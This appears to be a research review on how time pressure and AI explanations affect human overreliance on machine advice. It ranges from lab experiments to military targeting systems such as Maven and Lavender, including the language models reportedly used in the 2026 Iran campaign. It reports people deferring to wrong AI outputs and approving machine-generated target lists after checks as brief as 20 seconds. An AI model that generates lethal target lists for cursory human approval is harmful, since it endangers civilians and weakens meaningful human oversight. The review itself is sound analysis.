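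*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), another analysis of the experiment, examined cases in which the expert and the AI were both wrong. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate when their errors were similar, and 0.43 when it was far from the expert's own figure. The countdown seemed to weaken this effect, even though it increased reliance on the AI overall. Agreement is reassuring, but it is poor evidence if the same thing has misled both the expert and the AI. An analyst who, like the AI, had mistaken the tanker's cylinder for a launch tube would probably feel surer after seeing "launcher" on the screen.

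### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Analysts also have to read many documents against a deadline, and language models are now an obvious way to save time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 online volunteers seven documents, of varying relevance and reliability, about a company that had polluted a town's water. Acting as city council members, the volunteers had to decide whether to accept the company's proposal for dealing with the pollution in return for dropping lawsuits, and explain their decision in an essay. Each volunteer had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could ask a chatbot about the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

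When people had 10 minutes, the chatbot helped those who had it from the start. They averaged 3.80 points for their essays, compared with 2.75 for people without a chatbot. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references and judgements about sources, and lost points for errors. When people had 30 minutes, those without a chatbot scored higher than those who had it from the start, though the paper's detailed summary describes this only as a trend. People who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

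The extra 20 minutes improved the essays of people who had started on their own much more than those of people who had started with the chatbot. Claire Fu reports in an article for the University of Chicago that the people who started with the chatbot added very few arguments beyond those in its replies. Giving analysts more time may therefore not lead to better checking. If they first see a machine-written summary of a target file, they may leave much of the remaining time unused.

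In their own tests, Zhi and colleagues found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document. The experiment therefore shows the effect of reliable summaries on people's thinking, but not how many people would have noticed a false one.

### When an explanation is worth reading

Explanations can make people less likely to catch bad advice. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

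Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations fail to reduce overreliance on AI when they do not make its advice easier to check. In five experiments, 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI that recommended an exit. The explanation was a path drawn through the maze. On hard mazes, people who saw the path were less likely to accept a wrong exit than people who saw only the recommendation. The path made little difference on easier mazes, because people could find the way out themselves. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to read and how much money people could earn for being right.

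Suppose a hard maze takes 60 seconds to solve and following the drawn path takes 10. A person with 20 seconds cannot solve the maze but can check the answer. If the maze takes only 10 seconds to solve, the path saves no time. If the explanation takes 60 seconds to read, a person with 20 seconds must either trust the AI blindly or ignore it. An explanation is therefore useful when checking the answer with it takes less time than solving the problem and fits in the time available.

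An explanation must be quick to read, and it must also look different when the answer is wrong. Anyone can see when a bad path through a maze runs into a wall. A language model's fluent account of its own reasoning may look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong, and the previous tests of such accounts found that they can leave out what decided the answer.

The alien puzzles are only partly easy to check. A participant told that tranquillisers are right "because of low blood pressure" can confirm that they would work by reading two lines of rules, but has to read the rest to find out whether another medicine would work better. Swaroop and colleagues included second-best recommendations partly because people can easily verify that they would work and stop there. A targeting display could mislead operators in the same way if it showed good evidence that a vehicle might be a launcher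 but none that would help to rule out a water tanker.

Heat maps do badly by this standard because they contain no answer that an analyst can test. A map that highlights the tanker's cylinder in red may direct the analyst's eye to the right place, but the analyst still has to decide whether the cylinder is a launch tube, which was the original question.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of people working with saliency maps, using measures of performance that included accuracy and time taken. Some studies found benefits, but many found no effect or even worse performance. Benefits were less common when people had to interpret the image themselves than when they had to judge the AI, for example by predicting whether it was right. The maps usually helped people interpret images only when the AI was correct, and usually helped people judge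 the AI only when it was wrong.

An analyst identifying a vehicle has the first kind of task. On this evidence, a heat map would mostly help when the label was already right, which might save time but would not catch many errors. An engineer looking for faults in the detector has the second kind and could benefit more from the same map. The method used to produce the map made surprisingly little difference. Müller also notes that automated scores of a map's quality typically do not predict whether it helps people, so a more faithful map may not lead to better decisions.

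Explanations have helped in some technical work. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people diagnosed anomalies with an AI agent, once with explanations and once without. They performed better with explanations and reported more trust and confidence. But their trust did not depend significantly on whether the agent's accuracy was high, medium or low. With only ten people at each level, the study could have missed a real difference.

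### Brain measurements in air traffic control

Air traffic control is closer to a military operations room, since controllers watch moving tracks and must act before two of them meet. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training in a simulator in Toulouse. The software proposed new routes for aircraft that were getting too close to each other. It used a genetic algorithm, not a learned model. Such an algorithm generates many possible solutions, then repeatedly keeps mostly the best ones and varies them.

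The plain display showed the proposed routes and the orders to give. The other display added a heat map of the alternatives the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. This differs from a heat map of an image classifier. A controller who wondered whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right could check whether the area on the left was red. By the standard of the maze experiments, that is a good explanation because it answers a question that would otherwise take effort to work out.

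Participants wore a headset with eight electrodes that recorded their brain activity. The researchers estimated mental workload by dividing the strength of a brain rhythm at the front of the head, which tends to rise with effort, by the strength of one further back, which tends to fall. Workload was lower with the heat map for both experts and students, and people were more willing to use the tool with it. Both effects only just reached statistical significance, and the heat map accounted for under 2 per cent of the variation in workload.

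Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but their experiment measured neither. Participants' brain activity indicated a lower workload with the heat map, which could mean that the map made the proposal easier to check or that people checked it less. In interviews, however, the experts ultimately preferred the plain display. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information, and participants considered it more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. Determining which display works better would require data on errors and response times.

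### From volunteers to trained operators

Because Swaroop and colleagues assigned participants at random, the clocks are the most likely cause of the increase in overreliance in the second experiment. The size of that increase is much harder to generalize to a military crew, because the participants, who played alien doctors, had read some instructions, passed three practice puzzles and earned $7, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group.

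Blind acceptance can be sensible when mistakes do little harm. If only the total score had counted, a volunteer who spent five seconds copying each recommendation would have treated 240 aliens and scored 168, several times more than anyone who read the rules. Military operators have much stronger reasons to check than these volunteers did, and in the maze experiments higher rewards reduced overreliance. But even a motivated operator cannot finish a two-minute check when only one minute is available.

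Errors were also far more common than they would be in a system an armed force had accepted for service. Four in ten of the alien recommendations were second best or wrong, so volunteers had regular reminders to be careful. An operator whose system mislabels one track in 200 might go weeks without seeing a mistake, which could make overreliance worse. In experiments with lay users for a doctoral thesis, Zelun Tony Zhang found that people were especially likely to overrely on the AI when decisions were difficult and after repeated interactions with it. Common explanations based on input features did not solve the problem.

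Puzzle experiments probably overestimate what checking can achieve in combat, because the volunteers had everything they needed on the screen and all of it was true. The sailors on the USS Gettysburg did not know that their identification system had failed, and reading a display carefully cannot make up for missing or false data.

The study of pathologists gives better evidence on the effect of expertise. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, so someone with over 15 years in the field would score about 0.18 lower than someone with under five. That difference is substantial, but the experts as a group still moved about halfway towards the AI's advice. The researchers also point out that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of cases waiting, whereas a countdown applies to each case.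 An analyst with 100 targets a day faces the first kind of pressure, while a missile crew's is closer to the second.

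## Experiments with explanations in military tasks

Most participants in those experiments were civilians doing civilian tasks. Since the 1980s, researchers have also tested explanations in military tasks, such as choosing targets, identifying ships and aircraft, and controlling drones. Few of these studies used military personnel, and even fewer used a machine-learning model.

### Targeteers, pilots and ship commanders

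Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989), in *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*, asked eight US Air Force targeteers, the specialists who select targets for air strikes, to explain the recommendations of an expert system. Such a system applies rules and estimates from human experts, so it has no unreadable weights. For each part of an enemy airbase, such as its maintenance facilities, this system divided the number of enemy flights that an attack would prevent by the number of friendly flights it would need. An attack that prevented 20 enemy flights and needed 8 friendly ones would score 2.5. The system built a plan from the highest-scoring attacks and ranked the bases accordingly.

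The targeteers worked from a notebook of simulated screens. They had to identify the factors that had put three bases at the top of each day's list, and rank the parts of each base by their importance to its score. Everyone heard a briefing on how the system worked, but only four of the eight also got a one-page summary of its steps. Those four identified 65 per cent of the factors correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the others. They also put 64 per cent of the pairs of parts in the right order, compared with 55 per cent for the others. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

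The low scores matter more than the differences. The rules were written down and the sessions lasted about two hours, including the briefing, yet people who did this work professionally often could not say why the system had made its choices. They tended to work out their own list first and then ask why the system preferred one base to another. Tolcott and colleagues therefore recommended displays that let users compare two targets side by side. The researchers themselves noticed only after scoring the answers that the system gave high priority to aircraft parked in the open whenever there were just one or two of them, contrary to any reasonable answer. The figures for ordering the parts exclude those aircraft.

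An experiment by Lehner and Zirk in 1987 found a clearer benefit from learning about a system in advance. People solved problems better with an expert system if they had first seen a simple example of how it reasoned. They did best when their own method differed from the system's, which suggests that two methods can make up for each other's gaps if the person understands both.

Pilots have no time to study a list of factors, but a picture can give them similar information. *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat*, from the 1990s, describes simulated long-range fights between military pilots. One display showed the areas in which each side's missiles were likely to succeed, another showed only the enemy's area, and a third showed neither. Pilots attacked best and understood the situation best when they saw both areas, but they evaded missiles better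 when they saw only the enemy's.

The US Navy studied similar problems on ships after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), ran through most of the 1990s. Researchers found in interviews that officers usually recognised a situation by matching its features to a familiar pattern. When the features conflicted, officers tried to build a story to explain them. Designers supported the pattern matching with a graph of each track's movements, and the story building with a panel listing the evidence for and against the track being a threat and the assumptions a commander would have to make.

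In 1998, Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues described tests of these displays. Pairs of experienced officers handled simulated encounters close to shore, with and without the displays. When they had the displays, the officers needed less discussion to clarify what was happening, kept better track of the important contacts and more often took defensive action in time. This is some of the best evidence that a display can help real commanders under pressure. But the officers used all the displays together, so it is unclear from the results how much the panel of evidence contributed.

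### DARPA's explainable AI programme

By the mid-2010s, neural networks were outperforming older software at many tasks, but users could not read the rules the networks had learned. The US defence research agency DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016 and funded it from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still accurate, and explanations that would help people understand a system, trust it to the right degree and manage it effectively. Eleven teams worked on data-analysis software or autonomous systems, while another group studied the psychology of explanation.

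In one of the user studies, Andrew Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University (2019) showed 124 people a machine-learning program playing a simple strategy game. Some saw heat maps of what influenced its choices, some saw bar charts of the rewards it expected from each action, and others saw both or neither. Only the people who saw both understood the program significantly better than those who saw neither. Two explanations also take longer to study than one, and the extra time matters much more when someone is using a system in a fight than when they are learning about it.

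David Gunning and colleagues reviewed the whole programme in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021). About 12,700 people took part in its user studies, some 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through online work sites. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, though no single type of explanation suited everybody. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped most when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases.

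The finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong seems to conflict with the experiments in which explanations made people accept bad advice. Differences in people's tasks probably explain part of this. Gunning and colleagues found that explanations were most valuable when users needed to understand how a system made its decisions. That fits Müller's review, in which heat maps helped people more with judging an AI than with interpreting an image.

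Preference is weak evidence, since people can like an explanation that misleads them. The research programme also covered many kinds of task, from answering questions about pictures to playing games, and most of its participants were not military operators.

### Adding reasons and uncertainty to a live display

Meanwhile, researchers connected with the US Army were testing displays for operators who control several unmanned vehicles at once. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants played this role. For each mission, a program recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. In three out of eight missions, its top recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

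Each participant used three versions of the display. The simplest gave basic information about the plans, the next added the program's reasoning, and the fullest also covered uncertainty. The National Academies review reports how large the improvements were.

| Information added | Correct use of the program's advice | Correct rejection of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty, on top of reasoning | +2% | +14% |

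If these figures are percentage points, showing reasoning would produce about 0.9 more correct decisions over eight missions, and showing uncertainty would add another 0.5. Almost all the benefit of showing uncertainty came from participants rejecting wrong plans. Participants did not take longer to respond or report a higher workload with the fuller displays.

This is the strongest experimental case for showing reasons to an operator during a task, but the program's errors were of a kind that reasons can expose. Suppose the program recommends a boat because the boat will arrive first, and the operator knows that the commander wants to stay out of sight. The operator can read that reason in a second and see that the program did not consider concealment. A detector that mistakes a water tanker for a rocket launcher makes a different kind of error, because it has not overlooked an instruction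 that the analyst knows. Its stated reason might be "long cylinder on a truck", which is true of both vehicles, so it would not reveal the mistake.

Other experiments found that extra information helped less consistently. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report that adding uncertainty did not raise operators' trust any further. A display that shows uncertainty should sometimes make people trust it less, so this result is not necessarily a failure. They also report that greater transparency need not increase workload. The National Academies committee also cites work from 1990 in which people given a confidence level for each of several recommendations took longer to decide when the levels were high. One possible reason is that two options marked 90 per cent are harder to choose between than one marked 90 and one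 marked 40.

In Wright, Chen and colleagues' *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a program suggested route changes. When they had information only about their current route, seeing the program's reasons made them less likely to accept bad suggestions without checking. Adding ambiguous details made them more complacent again, and their performance fell. In another experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route. Differences between individuals then mattered more than the program's reasons, which had little effect, perhaps because people have less use for explanations when they can see the facts for themselves.

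### Reasons that people could already see

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested that possibility more directly, though they had expected a different result. On a screen resembling a simplified naval radar, 126 online participants had to find the one hostile ship among six. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. Participants moved their own ship up, down, left or right and watched how the others responded. About a quarter of all the ships' moves were random, so participants needed many moves to be sure.

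From the sixth move, a program highlighted the ship whose past moves best fitted one of the hostile patterns. Half of the participants also saw a written reason for the choice, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves. The highlighting raised accuracy from about 50 to 75 per cent and cut the average number of moves from 20 to 16. The written reason had no significant effect on either.

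| | Highlighting only | Highlighting and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 68% | 74% |
| Average number of moves | 15.1 | 16.5 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. Participants seemed to read the sentence, because they paused for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. They probably learned little from it, because once they had picked the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time with or without the sentence.

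The sentence might have been more useful if it had included the runner-up. For example, "Ship 2 has shadowed you for 13 of the last 15 moves, and ship 5 for 12" would have shown participants that the choice was close, which the highlighting alone could not do. The Air Force targeteers had wanted this sort of comparison. More trust in the program did not lead participants to rely on it correctly more often. The program was right about the ship 87 per cent of the time, so they would also have done better to follow it more often.

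People can sometimes use extra information at a much faster pace. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) had 180 online players defend cities from missiles in two-minute rounds. Three missiles appeared every four or five seconds, and 30 per cent were not heading for a city. Each group of 30 players tried a different display. The table gives the change in their score compared with playing unaided. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of dangerous missiles that players hit with the share of their hits that were on dangerous missiles.

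| What the display showed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Numbers giving each missile's priority | +0.05 |
| The path of each missile | +0.04 |
| Red squares, larger for more urgent targets | +0.04 |
| A graph of the team's performance | +0.01 |
| Symbols marking threats and non-threats | −0.04 |
| The order in which the program would aim | −0.08 |

These results come from rounds in which players did their own aiming. Like the pilots' launch zones, a line showing that a missile will miss the city lets a person judge the danger at a glance. The planned aiming order required players to keep track of the program's plan as well as the missiles. Trust again did not match performance, as players trusted the planned order more than the priority numbers even though the planned order lowered their scores.

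### Busy operators and persuasive explanations

A drone operator may also have several jobs at once. Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance and Reliance*, had 30 people carry out simulated drone command tasks. For one of the tasks, an AI raised alerts and gave simple explanations based on what it had perceived. The researchers varied the total workload and the priority of the AI-assisted task.

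Under a heavier workload, people did worse at that task and relied more on the AI, especially if the task had low priority. They also checked fewer of its alerts, even though many were false. Only the task's priority significantly affected whether they used the explanations. An operator may therefore ignore even a quick-to-read explanation because another task seems more important. If a commander tells a crew to concentrate on incoming missiles, the crew may not open the explanations for drone-video alerts, even if those explanations are improved.

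With enough time, people do use explanations, but not always well. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (August 2026), Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review alerts about cyberattacks on drones after the event. The alerts came from a machine-learning model made of many decision trees, a type for which a computer can calculate exact Shapley values quickly. Each person reviewed 20 alerts, which the researchers had chosen so that 14 were correct and six were incorrect.

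One group saw only the model's verdicts. A second group had a dashboard that showed Shapley values and the smallest input changes that would alter a verdict, and let them try other inputs. The third could get the same information by asking a chatbot. In the table, "Kept a correct judgement" is the share of cases in which people who were right at first kept their answer after the system gave a wrong one.

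| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct judgement | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate, but accepting every alert would have scored 70 per cent. If reviewers simply accepted or rejected each alert, we can infer from the figures that the dashboard raised their acceptance of correct alerts from about 76 to 93 per cent but left their acceptance of wrong ones at about 70 per cent, and that the chatbot raised acceptance of wrong alerts to about 80 per cent. Both explanations therefore made people more willing to believe correct alerts without helping them notice wrong ones.

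Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers discouraged people from looking at the underlying data. The groups had only 19 people each, so the difference between chatbot and dashboard deserves less weight than the difference between having explanations and having none. The researchers included wrong predictions with high confidence and correct ones with low confidence, so that people could not judge a prediction by the model's confidence alone. In ordinary use, confidence might have helped people more.

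### Advice without a reason

People may follow a machine even when it gives no reasons. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

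| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than chance after the robot disagreed with them. This could happen because people were right about two-thirds of the time before the robot responded, and a robot that disagrees at random is wrong whenever the person is right. The robot's manner made little difference, as people changed their identifications in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65 per cent with a machine that only displayed text.

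The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. A person who is 55 per cent sure, and who believes the robot is right 70 per cent of the time, should change the answer when the robot disagrees. The participants' mistake was to believe the robot was good at the task, and they had little evidence either way. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military target identification. But real operators may also wait a long time to learn whether a label was correct, so experience alone may not teach them when to doubt the machine.

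People do not always defer to a machine, or at least do not think they do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and several questioned whether a computer could understand morality. People may resist a machine's moral advice more than its reading of an image. Participants' own accounts may also miss some of the advice's influence. Holbrook and colleagues measured influence by recording answers before and after the advice.

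Familiarity with AI seems to affect how much people over-rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little experience were the most prone to overreliance, which levelled off among those with the most experience.

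Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser was wrong about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25.

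The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of cases where they got advice, compared with 23 per cent for the civilians. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to overreliance, and suggest that their military education and knowledge of AI may explain this.

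Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the untimed practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time. The civilians were right 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. One group also did the task in 2022 and the other in 2025, and public experience of AI changed a great deal in between.

The cadets' attention to testing is encouraging for people who think operators need evidence of reliability more than they need explanations. But the "extensively tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets' sensible response to the description did not help them. A statement about testing is useful only if the tests were real and covered conditions like those the operator faces.

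### Before, during or after the action

These results are relevant to the National Academies committee's judgement that operators under time pressure would decide from live displays and learn from explanations later. The committee accepted that explanations could also help directly when operators have time to read them before deciding.

According to the committee, Miller (2021) holds the rival view that even a live display is too much for a busy operator, so all such learning should happen before or after the action. Two findings give this view some support. In the drone-control experiment, people checked fewer alerts as their workload rose, and Lehner and Zirk found that a little instruction in advance improved later decisions.

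Players in the missile game benefited from priority numbers and missile paths even with a new missile every second or two, which suggests that the rival view is too pessimistic about simple displays. In the ship experiment, a single written sentence did not improve accuracy, even though the pace was slower. How much effort a display takes to read probably matters more than whether it is classed as transparency or explanation. The live screen can show a line on a map, but an account of how a model weighed ten factors belongs in a briefing.

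There is little direct evidence that explanations given during a task improve people's understanding afterwards. When Patton and colleagues removed the program for the last two rounds, participants who had seen its reasons were right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the others. This difference fits the committee's expectation but was not statistically significant.

The committee added that briefings may go out of date if a system keeps learning, which is a serious objection to relying on training alone. The objection applies less to a model that developers freeze before deployment, because a crew's knowledge of that version stays valid until the next update. The crew would then need to know what had changed. Tolcott and colleagues similarly recommended in 1989 that an expert system alert its users to changed values and highlight them on the screen.

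Some projects instead try to fit the explanation to the situation. Charles River Analytics, an American company that took part in the DARPA programme, has a $1.8 million contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory for a system called RELAX, according to the company's *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making*. RELAX explains programs that have learned by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward, and it tailors its explanations to the user. In JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025), a developer named Druce points to a famous move by a Go-playing program that no expert understood but proved decisive. Commanders would find it hard to trust a similar move in war without knowing the reasoning, though it might be brilliant.

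*Achieving Useful AI Explanations in a High-Tempo Complex Environment* proposes choosing the form of an explanation according to the time available, the user's skill and the device in use. *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from the military research alliance DAIS, suggests showing live explanations of sensor feeds at least while an operator gets used to a new system. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, point out that people in an emergency have no time to tell the software what they need, so it would have to infer their needs in other ways.

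Such designs could spare operators a lot of reading, but they depend on the software correctly predicting what the operator needs. If it shortens an explanation because the operator seems overloaded, it might omit the one fact that would have revealed an error. The National Academies committee considered it an open question when automatic adjustment would work better than letting users ask for more detail.

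### How close the experiments come to combat

| Study | Participants | Time or pace | How often the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolcott and colleagues | 8 Air Force targeteers | About two hours | – |
| Mercado and colleagues | People playing a drone operator | Eight missions per display | 38% |
| Patton and colleagues | 126 people online | Own pace, at most one move per second | 13% |
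| Daronnat and colleagues | 180 people online | Three missiles every 4 or 5 seconds | 20% |
| Alami and colleagues | 30 people | Several tasks at once | Many false alerts |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 57 people with AI experience | Review after the event | 30% |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 people in two experiments | 0.65 seconds per image, then unlimited | 50% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft | About 50% |

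The TADMUS officers and the fighter pilots were the most realistic participants, because they did a version of their own jobs under time pressure. Their displays organised information about the outside world, such as a track's history or a missile's reach, but did not explain the output of a neural network. The cadets had a military task and a strict time limit, but they were students, and the advice they received came without reasons.

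The experiments with the largest effects also used the least reliable machines. An armed force would be unlikely to field a system that was wrong half the time, so the rates at which people changed correct answers to wrong ones do not predict how many mistakes a real crew would make. They show what can happen when a person is unsure of an answer and the machine gives a different one. With a more reliable system, the person would usually be wrong when the answers differed, and deferring would usually be right, which would make the exceptions harder to catch.

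Most of the reasons on these screens were also true. Patton and colleagues' program had counted 13 shadowing moves out of 15, so its sentence matched its calculation exactly. A neural network that recognises vehicles has no such count, and an approximate explanation of its output may not match its actual calculation. Nguyen and colleagues explained a real learned model, but their participants had no deadline. No study in the table combined trained operators, a neural network's output, an explanation of that output and only seconds to decide.

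## How deployed targeting and defence systems are reviewed in practice

Armed forces already use trained people to approve machine recommendations in war. Outsiders know much more about how many targets these people handle than about how they check them. The available figures are official (published by governments), leaked (given to journalists by unnamed insiders) or estimated (worked out by outside analysts).

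### What Maven puts in front of a commander

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when intelligence analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Models were supposed to search the video and alert analysts to objects of interest. Its successor, the Maven Smart System built by Palantir, does far more. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the system has over 50,000 users (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He added at the hearing that every US combatant command now uses it (Rev, *Military Innovation Hearing*).

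Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). An analyst quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) called Maven "essentially an overlay". During the 2026 campaign against Iran, Stanley's teams connected new signals-intelligence feeds and met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours, so a reviewer might have been relying on a source that had been unavailable the day before.

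The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated how a target moves through Maven. A detection, such as a vehicle that a model has picked out, appears on the map, and the user moves it into the targeting process. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes the official giving the demonstration, who described this step as "left click, right click, left click". Maven then generates courses of action, which cover the unit best placed to strike, the munition and the direction of attack. After the strike, it can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. One approval may therefore rest on a label, a priority and a choice of weapon, each from a different program.

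Accounts differ on how much the language models do. Anthropic's Claude was added to the system in late 2024, and Klare writes that commanders could use the two together to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites unnamed sources who described a more modest role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents. Defense One (2026) also stresses that the chatbot is only one part of a larger system. The difference matters to a reviewer because a bad summary can mislead someone about one target, but they may never see a better target if the ranking is bad.

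Claude was one of at least two language models involved in the Iran campaign. The Pentagon has since barred its developer, Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June 2026, Stanley said in a sworn court declaration that a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven's work during the campaign. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself. Anyone tracing a summary from that campaign would first have to find out which company's model had written it.

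### The pace of the Iran campaign

The campaign began on 28 February 2026. The first row of the table comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which puts the first day's pace at ten times what was possible before Maven. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes the sworn figure in the second row. According to TechYes, an unnamed official told the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson that the US military could manage the figure in the last row with the help of language models.

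| Period | Targets | One every | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 86 seconds | Estimated |
| 96 hours | 2,000 | 2.9 minutes | Official, under oath |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | 4.2 minutes | Official |
| One day at full capacity | up to 5,000 | 17 seconds | Leaked |

Many people work at once, and they may have checked a target long before anyone attacked it, so the third column does not measure review time. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that fixed sites such as bases come from a list the US has built up over decades, which military lawyers examine. People look at each site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

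The first-day total is therefore weak evidence that targets were approved hastily, although vetting them months ahead did fail to identify a school in Minab. According to the same sources, the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter. Nobody can vet these targets months ahead, and the published totals don't separate them from fixed sites.

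Official statements about speed are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Stanley's statement credits the software with compressing targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and a page later with cutting the time to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. Neither figure separates computer time from human time. The seconds may cover only a search through the data, with approval taking as long as before, but if they also include approval, there was too little time for anyone to check much.

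### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used two systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes how the Gospel suggested buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender produced names of people. The official figure for the Gospel is 100 targets a day, up from 50 a year, but most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from leaks.

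The main source is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender targeting system had at one point marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and handling dozens a day. The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

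According to these officers, the army had earlier checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. It then let staff adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed. The 20-second check could have removed the women among them but would have passed every man the software had confused with someone else. A longer check would have helped little unless the officer had also looked at different evidence.

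Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, concludes that the people involved "were simply laundering algorithmic decisions". The Israeli military rejected this account. It told reporters in 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. Vision of Humanity likewise describes two stages of approval, in which an analyst passes each target to a more senior intelligence officer.

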